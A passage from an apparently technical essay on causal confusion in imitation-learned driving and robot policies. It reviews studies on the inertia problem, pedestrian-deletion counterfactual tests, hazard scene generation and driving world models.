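A car's speed reveals its previous action almost as well as a dashboard light does. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA simulator on a camera image, the car's speed and directions for the next junction. In the recordings, a stopped car, for example one at a red light, almost always stays still for the next tenth of a second. The policies learned that low speed means no throttle, so they stopped too much and had trouble setting off again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

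More data sometimes made the results worse. The demonstrator was a program that always obeyed traffic rules, and all the recordings came from one town. The table shows results on empty roads. The first two measures are averages over three runs of the benchmark.

| | 10 hours of data | 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| **Training town and weather** | | |
| Trips completed | 97% | 96% |
| Trips that timed out | 1% | 2% |
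| Traffic lights crossed on red | 47% | 27% |
| **New town and new weather** | | |
| Trips completed | 91% | 55% |
| Trips that timed out | 4% | 42% |
| Traffic lights crossed on red | 64% | 78% |

Timeouts can have other causes, but Codevilla and colleagues also counted failures in which the car sat still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These increased with more data too. In the new town with familiar weather, however, timeouts on empty roads fell from 13% to 8%.

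The red-light figures matter more for checking rules the demonstrators never broke. In the new town and weather, the policy ran 78% of red lights, barely better than the 82% of an older policy trained without any examples of stopping for them. A tester who stayed in the training town would conclude that ten times as much data had made the policy much more law-abiding.

The researchers reduced the inertia problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This made the network more likely to use visual cues for how fast to drive, such as free space or a traffic light. With 10 hours of data, the change raised the share of completed trips on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

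### When the rule and its companion never separate

The brake light is a relatively easy case. The policy's own driving breaks the link between the light and the right action, so a single test drive would probably reveal the fault. But many things that accompany a rule don't depend on what the car does.

Suppose the recordings include drivers waiting behind tractors at solid lines. Every solid-line road in the recordings has streetlights, and every dashed-line road is unlit. One policy learns to wait when the line is solid, and another learns to wait when there are streetlights.

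| Road | Policy that reads the line | Policy that reads the streetlights |
|---|---|---|
| Solid line, lit | Waits | Waits |
| Dashed line, unlit | Overtakes | Overtakes |
| Solid line, unlit | Waits | Overtakes |
| Dashed line, lit | Overtakes | Waits |

The recordings contain only the first two kinds of road, so no score on them can distinguish the two policies, even if the tester held some recordings back from training. Closed-loop driving on the same roads doesn't help either, because nothing the car does changes the streetlights. The tester has to find or create the other two kinds of road. The unlit road with a solid line is the dangerous case, and the tester needs the lit road with a dashed line to rule out mere caution.

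Even a few exceptions in the recordings may not be enough. If one in a thousand of these encounters is on an unlit road with a solid line, the policy that relies on streetlights loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy across all the encounters. A tester could easily mistake that for random variation between training runs.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for auditing trained driving planners, makes the same point about correlations that always hold. The researchers programmed a simulated planner to brake near roadside mailboxes in all weather, and near billboards only in sunshine. A statistical test for behaviour that changed with the weather caught the billboards but couldn't catch the mailboxes. CADET instead uses physics to decide which objects should matter. It removes each detected object from the planner's input, measures how much the plan changes,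 and flags objects that have a large effect even though they are too far from the car's path to matter.

On 81 frames of real driving, objects that physically mattered influenced a planner called SparseDrive 9.5 times as much, on average, as objects that didn't. In an average frame, though, the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan about as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison makes the planner look worse than it is, because it picks out the worst case from about 50 objects in each frame. For a solid line, an auditor would need to take the standard from the traffic code instead of physics, because paint doesn't stop a car.

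### Whether larger models and datasets still show the effect

Scaling up can reduce causal confusion. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing policies with up to 1.2 billion parameters on over 8,300 hours of human play. The policies could see their previous actions, and they showed pronounced causal confusion when trained on little data. Larger models and more training made them rely more on the true causes, both in a toy problem where this reliance could be measured exactly and in real games where it could be measured approximately.

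The study's data were unusually varied, covering many games and styles of play. Under 1% came from people who took over when a policy got stuck. In those recordings, the policy's previous action is a poor guide to what the person does next. I expect such examples to help separate the two, although the overall result doesn't isolate their effect.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that a large dataset alone doesn't prevent shortcut learning. They studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In simulation, three of these policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks came from different parts of the collection, and the policies had apparently learned to choose the task by how the scene looked.

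The researchers then reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task errors. The original two tasks still appeared from only one position each, so separating the cues for one task helped with the others. In a simulated test, however, going from two camera positions to ten, with a different position for each task, reduced success to zero.

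More recordings of the same kind can make a policy more skilled without much changing what it responds to. In *PerturBot* (2026), going from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, by 18 percentage points, but a score for how much the policy relied on task-relevant evidence rose by only 0.04. With training designed to keep the policy from relying on shortcuts, the same increase in data raised success by 48 points and the score by 0.30. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) found that a smaller model, SmolVLA, did not improve meaningfully on completely random object positions when demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 100,000.

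Driving planners still have a version of the stay-stopped problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how common designs let a planner rely on the car's own motion instead of understanding the scene, and proposes processing the two separately. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning and note that fixes for one form of it haven't been shown to work for others.

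For the solid line, a small set of recordings from unlit roads with solid lines would probably help more than another year of recordings from the roads already covered, as long as the tester keeps some of the unlit roads out of the training data.

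## Deleting the pedestrian from the scene

If the recordings never separate a rule from the things that accompany it, a tester can edit them. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real driving images with a pedestrian near the car's path, deleted the pedestrian, and measured how six published driving policies changed their plans. They also darkened the original images to look like night. A policy that has learned not to drive into people should change its plan much more when the pedestrian is deleted than when the image is darkened.

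Driving data contains almost no violations of this rule. Three of the six policies learned from the training set of *NAVSIM* (2024), a driving benchmark that excludes every scene where the human driver's own path scored below 0.8 out of 1. A path that hits a pedestrian scores zero, so the filter removes any scene where the driver hit one.

### How the six policies learned to drive

Only two of the six, LTF and DiffusionDrive, are certainly trained purely to imitate human drivers. LTF plans from front-camera images and the car's own motion. DiffusionDrive generates several candidate paths, but *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that training corrects only the candidate closest to the human's path, and many of the others lead to collisions as a result. The DiffusionDriveV2 model starts from DiffusionDrive's weights and adds reinforcement learning to steer all the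 candidates away from collisions. It also uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

The other three are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output driving actions and are built on a model pretrained on images and text. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by copying a rule-based program. Half of its training samples pair an instruction with an alternative path, and some of those paths are deliberately unsafe, such as one aimed at another vehicle (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SimLingo*). The model also learns to refuse unsafe instructions unless a special flag is on. Its training data therefore contain violations, but these are labelled.

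AutoVLA first learned from human driving and written reasoning. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reinforcement stage that can use a driving score covering safety as its reward, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether the version they tested includes it. Alpamayo 1.5 learned from 80,000 hours of driving and then went through reinforcement learning, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The reward for its predecessor, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), included a penalty for collisions. Human annotators also removed illegal or unsafe driving from the reasoning examples they labelled.

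### Three versions of each frame

To delete a pedestrian, Yang and colleagues locate the person with the dataset's 3D labels, outline them with a segmentation program, and fill the gap with plausible background using an inpainting program. For the policy with lidar, they also delete the laser points on the pedestrian. Some of the VLAs use several cameras, but the researchers edit only the front view, so they keep only frames where the pedestrian appears in no other view. The night-style version keeps everything in the scene but lowers the brightness and colour saturation and adds a blue tint and some noise.

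They then ran an object detector, separate from all six policies, on every version. It found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the night-style images. An unchanged plan would mean nothing if the deletion had failed, and darkening the images would have amounted to another deletion if it had hidden the pedestrian.

Inpainting can leave smudges that themselves affect the plan. The researchers measured this effect by pasting inpainted patches onto empty road, which changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. The smudges therefore make the policies look slightly more responsive to pedestrians than they are. The failed deletions make the policies look less responsive, but there are too few of them to hide a response in most scenes.

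The CADET audit by Guo and colleagues needs no inpainting, but it works only for planners with an internal list of detected objects that the tester can edit.

### From two plans to a verdict

Each policy outputs a planned path, and Yang and colleagues compare positions on it every tenth of a second for 2.5 seconds. Let O be the plan for the original image, R the plan with the pedestrian removed and N the plan for the night-style image. The two displacements are

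F = average over t of |O(t) − R(t)|

I = average over t of |O(t) − N(t)|

where the bars mean the distance in metres between the two planned positions at time t. F is the plan change caused by the pedestrian, and I is the plan change caused by the lighting.

A large F doesn't show that the policy avoids the pedestrian, because the plan could have moved closer to the pedestrian. The researchers count a response as avoidance only if F is at least 0.5 metres and seeing the pedestrian increases the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. Where they have a night-style plan, F must also exceed I. Clearance is the distance from the car's planned position to the pedestrian's recorded position at the same moment, minus 1.4 metres to account for the size of the car and the person.

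In an example with invented numbers, a pedestrian stands still in the car's path, 10.9 metres ahead. Each plan is a straight line at constant speed.

| Version (invented numbers) | Planned speed | Distance after 2.5 s | Clearance after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 m/s | 8 m | 1.5 m |
| Pedestrian removed | 4.0 m/s | 10 m | −0.5 m (contact) |
| Night-style | 3.6 m/s | 9 m | 0.5 m |

The gap between the first two plans grows steadily from zero to 2 metres, so F is 1 metre. In the same way, I is 0.5 metres. Seeing the pedestrian increases the average clearance by 1 metre, so the policy is avoiding the pedestrian. If the policy had sped up to 4.8 m/s on seeing the pedestrian, F would still be 1 metre, but the car would have hit the pedestrian sooner.

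A second measure scores how much safety the policy gains from seeing the pedestrian, on a scale from −1 to 1:

¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS)]

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't. C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range 0 to 1. T is the fraction of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the clearance drops below 1 metre. S is the average clearance in metres, with each value capped at 10. The tanh function keeps the contribution from S between −1 and 1. The invented frame scores (1 + 1 + 0.12 + 0.76)/4 = 0.72.

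### Fifteen responses in 787 cases

The avoidance count comes from testing six policies on 246 NAVSIM scenes in Singapore at the cars' recorded speeds. Of the 1,476 cases, 35 were genuine avoidance. The count is low partly because the recording car was standing still in most of the scenes, so a plan that didn't change was usually correct.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran every scene again with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s, and looked only at binding situations, where the plan made with the pedestrian deleted would come within 1 metre of the pedestrian's position. Across all the speeds, 15 of the 787 binding cases (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. For every policy, deleting the pedestrian changed the median clearance by at most 0.03 metres and the median planned distance by at most 0.08 metres.

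When plans did move at the recorded speeds, they were about as likely to move towards the pedestrian as away. Of 121 such cases, clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42. SimLingo produced 32 of the decreases and only 13 of the increases. The other five policies rarely responded, but when they did, they mostly moved away from the pedestrian (30 times, compared with 10 towards).

Results on the safety scale were similar for a different dataset, nuScenes, which has frames from Boston and Singapore. In cases that needed a reaction, seeing the pedestrian improved safety by between 0.00 and 0.10 on this scale, depending on the policy. When the human driver's recorded path replaced the policy's plan, the score was 0.57. That score also reflects other differences between the two paths, so it isn't a pure measure of how people respond to pedestrians.

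### Whether the method could have missed the responses

The definition of avoidance probably misses some braking. Suppose a car is moving at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. A plan that drives straight through the pedestrian has an average clearance of 3.6 metres over 2.5 seconds, because the car is far past the person by the end. A plan that brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 3.6 metres short also averages 3.6 metres. Under the published formula, braking gains almost no clearance, so it doesn't count as avoidance.

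The 15 may therefore be an undercount. But that braking would also shorten the planned distance from 20 metres to 6.4, and the median planned distance barely changed. The movement threshold is also low, because extra braking of 0.5 m/s², much gentler than an ordinary stop, is enough to shift a moving car's plan by 0.5 metres on average. The medians are better evidence than the count for the conclusion that most plans did not depend on the pedestrian.

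The altered speeds are a bigger concern. In many scenes, the policy received images from a stationary car along with a speed reading of 8 m/s. AutoVLA also receives several past frames, which would contradict the reading. A policy might behave strangely with such inputs even if it would respond properly on the road. Adding speeds of 2 and 6 m/s didn't change how the policies ranked on two of the paper's other measures, but this doesn't show that the policies respond to these inputs as they would to normal ones. At the recorded speeds, one of 53 binding cases was genuine avoidance, which is the same 1.9%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, even if the cases were independent.

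We also don't know what the human driver would have done at 8 m/s. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which tests how driving models reason about changed scenes, notes that this problem affects every counterfactual test on real recordings, because nobody can replay the scene with the change.

The tests are also open-loop, whereas on a road a policy replans continually and might respond to the pedestrian a moment later. In the main set of nuScenes frames, the pedestrian in the car's path is 5 to 12 metres away. A car at 8 m/s covers that distance in 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, so a later plan might come too late. At lower speeds the policy has more time to respond, and only a closed-loop test would show whether it does.

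### Safe because the plan is short

The table shows the results on the nuScenes frames. Planned distance is relative to the distance the human drove. Collisions are judged against the pedestrian's recorded movements, even for plans made with the pedestrian removed from the image. The last column is the average F divided by the average I.

| Policy | Planned distance | Safety gained from seeing the pedestrian | Collisions at 8 m/s, visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, removed | Pedestrian effect ÷ lighting effect |
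|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% | 36.6% | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.25 |

DiffusionDrive's planned path rarely hits the pedestrian, but it crosses the same spot about as rarely after the pedestrian is deleted. It typically plans to drive only half as far as the human did, so its path usually ends before reaching that spot. Its plans may be short partly because the images are unfamiliar, since DiffusionDrive was trained on NAVSIM data. Yang and colleagues warn that DiffusionDrive and LTF are safe only while their plans stay short, so anyone who retrains them to drive further should test them again.

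Planned distance doesn't fully explain the collision rates. Alpamayo 1.5 plans slightly further than AutoVLA but collides about a third as often. DiffusionDriveV2 has the fewest collisions and gains the most from seeing the pedestrian. This might be due to its reinforcement learning or its lidar, but the gain is small.

Ordinary scores can reward short plans. The original NAVSIM score is zero if the car hits another road user or leaves the road. Otherwise it is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). A plan that makes only half the reference progress but is otherwise perfect scores (5 × 0.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.79, while one that makes full progress and hits a pedestrian scores zero. This ranking of outcomes is sensible, but a policy can score 0.79 without detecting the pedestrian.

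Comparing plans with the human's recorded path is even less informative here, because deleting the pedestrian changed the error between them by at most 0.07 metres for any policy. Guo and colleagues similarly found that suppressing the objects a planner wrongly relied on changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres.

The ranking also depends on which scenes are scored. On a newer version of the NAVSIM score, AutoVLA ranked first of the six across all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian near the car's path. Staying within the mapped road accounted for 95% of the variation in the overall score, so the overall ranking contained little information about how the six handled pedestrians.

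### Lighting moved the plans more

On average, the night-style edit changed every policy's plan more than deleting the pedestrian did. On the nuScenes frames, the effect of deleting the pedestrian was only 23% to 47% as large. When Yang and colleagues kept only the edits that passed the detector check, the range was 30% to 64%.

These ratios alone don't show that the policies ignore pedestrians. Darkening changes the whole image, while deleting a pedestrian changes only a small part of it, and often the correct plan is the same with or without the pedestrian. Lighting also matters somewhat to driving, because a careful driver may slow down in the dark.

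But caution can't explain why three of the policies sped up. DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the night-style images, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed by 8% and kept more distance, while the other two barely changed speed. Yang and colleagues altered the images with a formula instead of filming at night, so the policies may behave differently in real darkness.

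### From Boston to Singapore

A tester would like to examine a policy in one city and know how it will behave in another. The researchers registered seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames before computing any results for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covers only five of the six policies because NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 after the researchers registered their predictions.

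One prediction concerns steadiness, meaning how little a plan changes when the researchers delete a pedestrian who required no reaction. The score is exp(−F/0.5), where F is the plan's shift in metres, so it is 1 if the plan stays the same and 0.37 if the plan shifts by half a metre. SimLingo scored 0.44 overall, and the other policies scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

| Prediction from Boston | Result in Singapore |
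|---|---|
| Lighting moves every policy's plan more than the pedestrian does | Held |
| Policies keep a similar order by planned distance | Held (rank correlation 0.90) |
| Policies keep a similar order by steadiness, with SimLingo last | Held (rank correlation 0.60) |
| SimLingo collides most, about equally often with the pedestrian removed | Held |
| Safety gained from seeing the pedestrian stays below 0.15, allowing for uncertainty | Failed for two policies |
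| More than 70% of scores stay within their Boston ranges | Failed (60%) |
| Policies whose two plan changes point in more different directions shift less between cities | Failed (the opposite happened) |

The steadiness result only just reached the required correlation of 0.60. A random ordering of the five policies would reach that correlation and also put SimLingo last about 9% of the time. The prediction about safety gained failed because the estimates were too imprecise. Those for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were only 0.09 and 0.11, but their upper limits were 0.18 and 0.20. The Boston results were a fair guide to which policies would plan furthest or collide most, but not to the exact scores.

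Simpler tests may predict just as well which policies keep their distance from pedestrians. Across six policies, steadiness in Boston had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often each policy kept at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes. A count of planned collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes, with no image editing, had a correlation of 0.81, and the NAVSIM leaderboard score had one of only 0.09. With so few policies, the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 isn't meaningful. Editing the images is more useful for finding out why a policy keeps its distance, which a collision count doesn't show.

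### How many frames a verdict needs

To estimate how much driving near a pedestrian each verdict required, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the 170 nuScenes frames that all six policies shared. They counted each frame as five seconds of such driving.

| Verdict | Frames needed | Driving near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting moves the plan more than the pedestrian does | 14 | 70 seconds |
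| Planned distance differs from the human's (four policies) | 51 | About 4 minutes |
| Seeing the pedestrian makes any difference to safety (five policies) | 57 to 1,326 | 5 minutes to nearly 2 hours |

The number of frames needed depends on how close the result is to the threshold. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of frames, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. AutoVLA plans almost exactly as far as the human, so showing that its distance differs at all would take hundreds or thousands of frames. SimLingo has no figure in the last row because its estimated safety gain is zero.

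Ranking the policies takes fewer frames. Ten were usually enough to get roughly the right order by planned distance, and 40 by steadiness. These figures assume that new frames resemble the 170 in the pool. More frames from Boston wouldn't remove a real difference between Boston and Singapore.

The most important question for this rule is whether the policy responds to a pedestrian it would otherwise reach. It also takes the most data to answer, because only binding cases count, and at the recorded speeds only 53 of the 1,476 NAVSIM cases were binding.

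Yang and colleagues plan to record the same scenes with and without a real pedestrian, which would avoid inpainting and provide more of the cases they need. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) makes the opposite edit, inserting a hazard into a real scene. The human driver's recorded path may then run through the hazard, so it no longer shows what a good driver would do. The benchmark therefore scores the policy by whether its new plan leaves enough room around the hazard.

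## Generating hazards that the driving logs lack

Deleting a pedestrian from an image tests a policy's plan at one moment. Testers also need scenes in which a hazard develops over time and the policy has to respond, but careful drivers record few near misses. They do record many scenes in which a hazard never developed because somebody else behaved well, such as a van waiting at a side road while the recording car drives past. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes such a scene and generates a version in which the van doesn't wait.

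### Which driver kept the scene safe

CounterScene works on a top-down record of where every road user was, not on camera images. It starts with a recorded scene in which the ego car (the one that made the recording) had no collision. For every other road user, it finds the point where that road user's path came closest to the ego car's path, even if the two were there at different times. It then works out the gap between their arrival times, Δt, and their relative speed, v. If the paths cross, the danger score is

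v / (Δt + 0.5)

Suppose the van pulled out two seconds after the ego car had passed, with a relative speed of 10 m/s. The van's score is 10/2.5 = 4. Another car that crossed 4.5 seconds after the ego car, with a relative speed of 12 m/s, scores 2.4, so the program picks the van. For vehicles travelling in the same direction, the score uses the closest distance instead of the time gap. The program checks these vehicles only if no crossing vehicle qualifies.

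Jing and colleagues call this causal identification, but the score only measures how close the scene came to a collision. The program doesn't rerun the scene to check that a crash would follow if the van didn't wait. To test whether the choice of vehicle matters, they changed only the generator's selection rule. Their rule led to collisions in 11 of 100 scenes, compared with 10 for a random choice and 8 for a rule based on time to collision. The effect on realism was clearer. With their rule, the generated paths were 0.72 metres from the recorded ones on average, compared with at least 1 metre for the other rules. If the program picks a vehicle that was never close to a conflict, it has to distort that vehicle's path much more to cause one.

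### Removing the safety margin

The generator is a diffusion model, which starts with random paths for everyone in the scene and removes the randomness over 100 steps until the paths resemble real traffic. As it does so, CounterScene adjusts the van's path to reduce

w₁(|E − c| + |V − c|) + w₂|E − V|

where c is the point where the paths cross, E and V are the positions of the ego car and the van when each is due there, and the bars mean distance. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the type of conflict and its danger score. The first part draws the van into the crossing, and the second brings the two vehicles together.

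In the second half of the process, the program also moves the later vehicle's target arrival time earlier by shrinking the time gap to Δt(1 − p), where p rises from 0 to 1 as generation proceeds. The van's two-second delay becomes one second at the halfway point, 0.2 seconds at p = 0.9 and zero at the end. Removing this step lowered the collision rate from 11.0% to 7.5%, a bigger drop than removing any other single component caused.

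To keep the scene realistic, the program changes only the van's path directly. Everyone else follows the learned traffic model and can react, for example by braking. The push towards a conflict starts weak and grows fifteenfold, so that the van's path takes a natural shape first. Separate penalties discourage jerky movement and leaving the road.

*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead gets realism by searching Waymo's recordings for a road user in a similar situation and transferring that road user's behaviour to the scene under test. It can also search for rare behaviour. The hazard then comes from something a real driver did, but a tester can't reproduce behaviour that nobody in the recordings showed.

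### What the collision rates measure

Jing and colleagues compared CounterScene with five other generators on 100 scenes from nuScenes. The table shows the share of scenes in which the ego car collided, averaged over simulations of different lengths, and how far the generated paths were from the recorded ones.

| Generator | Collisions, 1–4 s | Collisions, 5–7 s | Collisions, 8–10 s | Distance from recording, 8–10 s |
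|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.48 m |
| CTG++ | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 2.96 m |
| CCDiff | 1.3% | 8.7% | 12.3% | 2.09 m |
| VAE | 1.3% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 3.09 m |
| STRIVE | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| CounterScene | 3.3% | 14.7% | 22.7% | 1.88 m |

The paper's main comparison is with CCDiff, which it calls the strongest baseline, and shows a rise from 12.3% to 22.7%. But STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff in the longest simulations, so the lead over the best competitor on this measure is 7.4 percentage points.

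The figures are also noisy. CCDiff's collision rate is 18% for seven-second simulations but 9% for eight-second ones. Extending a simulation can't undo a collision, so these must be separate runs with quite different outcomes. CounterScene's rate at ten seconds is 26% in the main comparison and 32% in a later one. On a second dataset, nuPlan, CounterScene and CCDiff tied at 40.2% after seven seconds, although CounterScene's paths stayed closer to the recordings.

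These rates don't measure how well any driving policy copes, because each method kept the most dangerous of the 16 versions it generated for each scene, and the learned traffic model also drove the ego car. To test a policy, a tester would have to put it in control of that car and count how often it crashes. Distance from the recording is also a limited measure of realism, because a generator that changed nothing would score a perfect zero.

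CounterScene also searches only for collisions. To test the solid-line rule, a tester would slow the vehicle ahead and clear the opposite lane, which makes a collision less likely. The tester would therefore need to give the generator a different goal.

### Whether a safe response existed

In some of CounterScene's examples, the vehicle behind the ego car fails to brake and hits it. The ego car may have had no way to avoid this. An unavoidable crash isn't evidence that the policy lacks the rule against collisions, because a policy that had learned the rule would crash too. Jing and colleagues don't describe any check for such cases.

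*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checks, as it generates each hazard, that the ego car could avoid it. The program reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D, adds a vehicle and searches for a path on which that vehicle would hit the ego car if the ego car kept to its recorded path. For each candidate, it tries a range of responses for the ego car that combine changes of speed with moves to the side. It keeps the scene only if at least one response is physically possible, keeps the ego car on the road and avoids both the added vehicle and the rest of the traffic.

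When the search covered only the added vehicle's behaviour, it produced 107 conflicts in 150 attempts, and the program found no safe response in 15.0% of those conflicts. When the search also covered the ego car's possible responses, it produced 105 conflicts, and the share in which the program found no safe response fell to 1.0%.

Three published driving models then planned paths that led to collisions in 19.1% to 21.4% of cases in the altered test set, compared with 1.7% to 2.2% in the original one. About a fifth of the scenes in the altered set were unchanged, because RiskStage had found no valid conflict for them. It had found a way out of every conflict it generated, so these collisions can more fairly be attributed to the models. Training on similar generated scenes reduced the collision rate by only 9% to 12% in relative terms.

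RiskStage's check can be wrong in both directions. It might miss a safe response outside the range it tries, and it assumes that the surrounding traffic will keep to its recorded movements. It also uses the added vehicle's path in advance, whereas a driver has to notice the danger first. Suppose a van pulls out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. If the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 8.3 metres, but with a one-second delay it needs 18.3 metres and hits the van. RiskStage records the last moment at which a safe response still works, so a tester could require that moment to come at least a second after the hazard becomes visible.

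*CriticalScenes* (2026) pairs each generated threat with a path that avoids it by braking or steering. It excludes all rear-end collisions and rejects head-on threats that the car cannot feasibly avoid by steering. *SaFeR* (2026) first replays the ego car's recorded path to confirm that the generated vehicle creates a conflict, then lets a reactive planner drive the car.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks for a way out after a crash has happened. It calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead of more than

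v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

metres, where v is its speed in m/s. At 20 m/s, this is about 32 metres. The paper calls the result weak evidence that a scene exposes a correctable fault, and that seems right. A car hit from behind on an open road has plenty of clear distance ahead, so this test would call the crash avoidable even though braking would make it worse.

### World models trained on safe endings

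A world model predicts what a vehicle or robot would observe after given actions. Testers can use one as a simulator, but a world model trained on careful driving has the same gap in its data as the policy it is meant to test. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this gap survivorship bias, because the dangerous situations that do appear in the recordings almost always end safely.

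The researchers demonstrated the problem with 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the recording car. They gave two video world models, Vista and GEM, an image from half a second to two seconds before the collision, along with the car's path. The models often generated a future without a crash. A policy that drove into another car in such a simulator might therefore appear to have done nothing wrong.

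To fix this, they trained a new world model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and accident footage, with extra weight on the parts of the image that show other road users. The model predicted imminent collisions more faithfully and rarely generated false ones in ordinary driving. They also tested it on uneventful clips from the accident dataset, to check that it hadn't learned to predict a crash whenever the video looked like dashcam footage. *ReSim* (2025) fills the same gap with dangerous driving from a simulator.

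Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, generated the missing incidents with a general-purpose video model. People then checked each clip, marked when the incident began and recorded whether the ego car caused it and, if so, what it should have done instead. Without these clips, the researchers' planning model was no better than chance at ranking hazardous futures above safe ones, scoring 0.49 to 0.52 out of 1. With them, it scored 0.93 to 0.96. But each generated incident was paired with a real recording in training, so if the test used similar pairs, the model may have partly learned to recognise generated video.

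CounterScene's traffic model also learned from nuScenes, which contains almost no collisions. This matters more for the seconds before an impact, because the model trained on few examples of drivers reacting to a van that pulls out without warning. A tester can stop the simulation at the impact itself, so the lack of collision data is less of a problem there.

### Replaying the same world with a different action

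Testers also use world models to predict what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had acted differently. As with edited images, real recordings can't show whether the prediction is right. Zhang, Cui and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, where they could replay the same world exactly (*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, 2026).

The benchmark has 186 cases from 72 starting arrangements of the ego car and one other vehicle. For each case, the researchers ran the simulation three times:

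| Run | Ego car | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | Original speed | Pulls out, cuts in or brakes |
| True counterfactual | Speeds up, slows down or stops | Does the same as in the recorded drive |
| Event-free comparison | Same as in the true counterfactual | Carries on or stays waiting |

All three runs begin with the same 1.5 seconds of video. The world model receives this opening and the ego car's new path, then generates the next second.

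The score measures whether the generated video looks more like the true counterfactual or the event-free comparison. An image-recognition network first turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that the researchers can compute how similar two videos are. Let D be the generated video's similarity to the true counterfactual minus its similarity to the event-free run. Let d be one minus the similarity between those two runs. The recovered fraction is

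(D + d) / 2d

The recovered fraction is 1 if the generated video matches the true counterfactual, 0 if it matches the event-free run and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both. For example, the generated video might have a similarity of 0.80 to the true counterfactual and 0.84 to the event-free run, while the two runs have a similarity of 0.90 to each other. The recovered fraction is then (−0.04 + 0.10)/0.20 = 0.3.

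| | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| All cases, using the rest of the recording | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Both models usually generated an outcome closer to the one in which nothing happened. This isn't surprising in the side-street cases, because the opening doesn't reveal that a car is about to emerge. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models were predicting a plausible future under the new action, but the question was about a specific drive whose outcome was already recorded.

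For the last row, the researchers supplied that outcome. They estimated the distance to each point in the later recorded frames, worked out how those points would look from the car's new position, and let the world model fill in the rest. They didn't retrain either model, so the improvement came from the extra information.

Even a good score doesn't prove that the model has reproduced the right event. When the researchers supplied frames from a different case of the same type, the recovered fraction was still 0.62 to 0.64, although a separate image-quality measure got much worse. The benchmark also covers only one second, during which the other vehicle follows a script and can't react to the ego car, and it doesn't test whether the models can show the consequences of a crash. Both models learned mainly from real footage, so CARLA's graphics may have put them at a disadvantage.

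A tester who wants to replay a real incident with a new policy should give the world model the whole recording. If they want a new hazard instead, they should specify it explicitly, because a model that is only continuing a scene of a quiet street will probably keep it quiet.

### Robot policies in a video simulator

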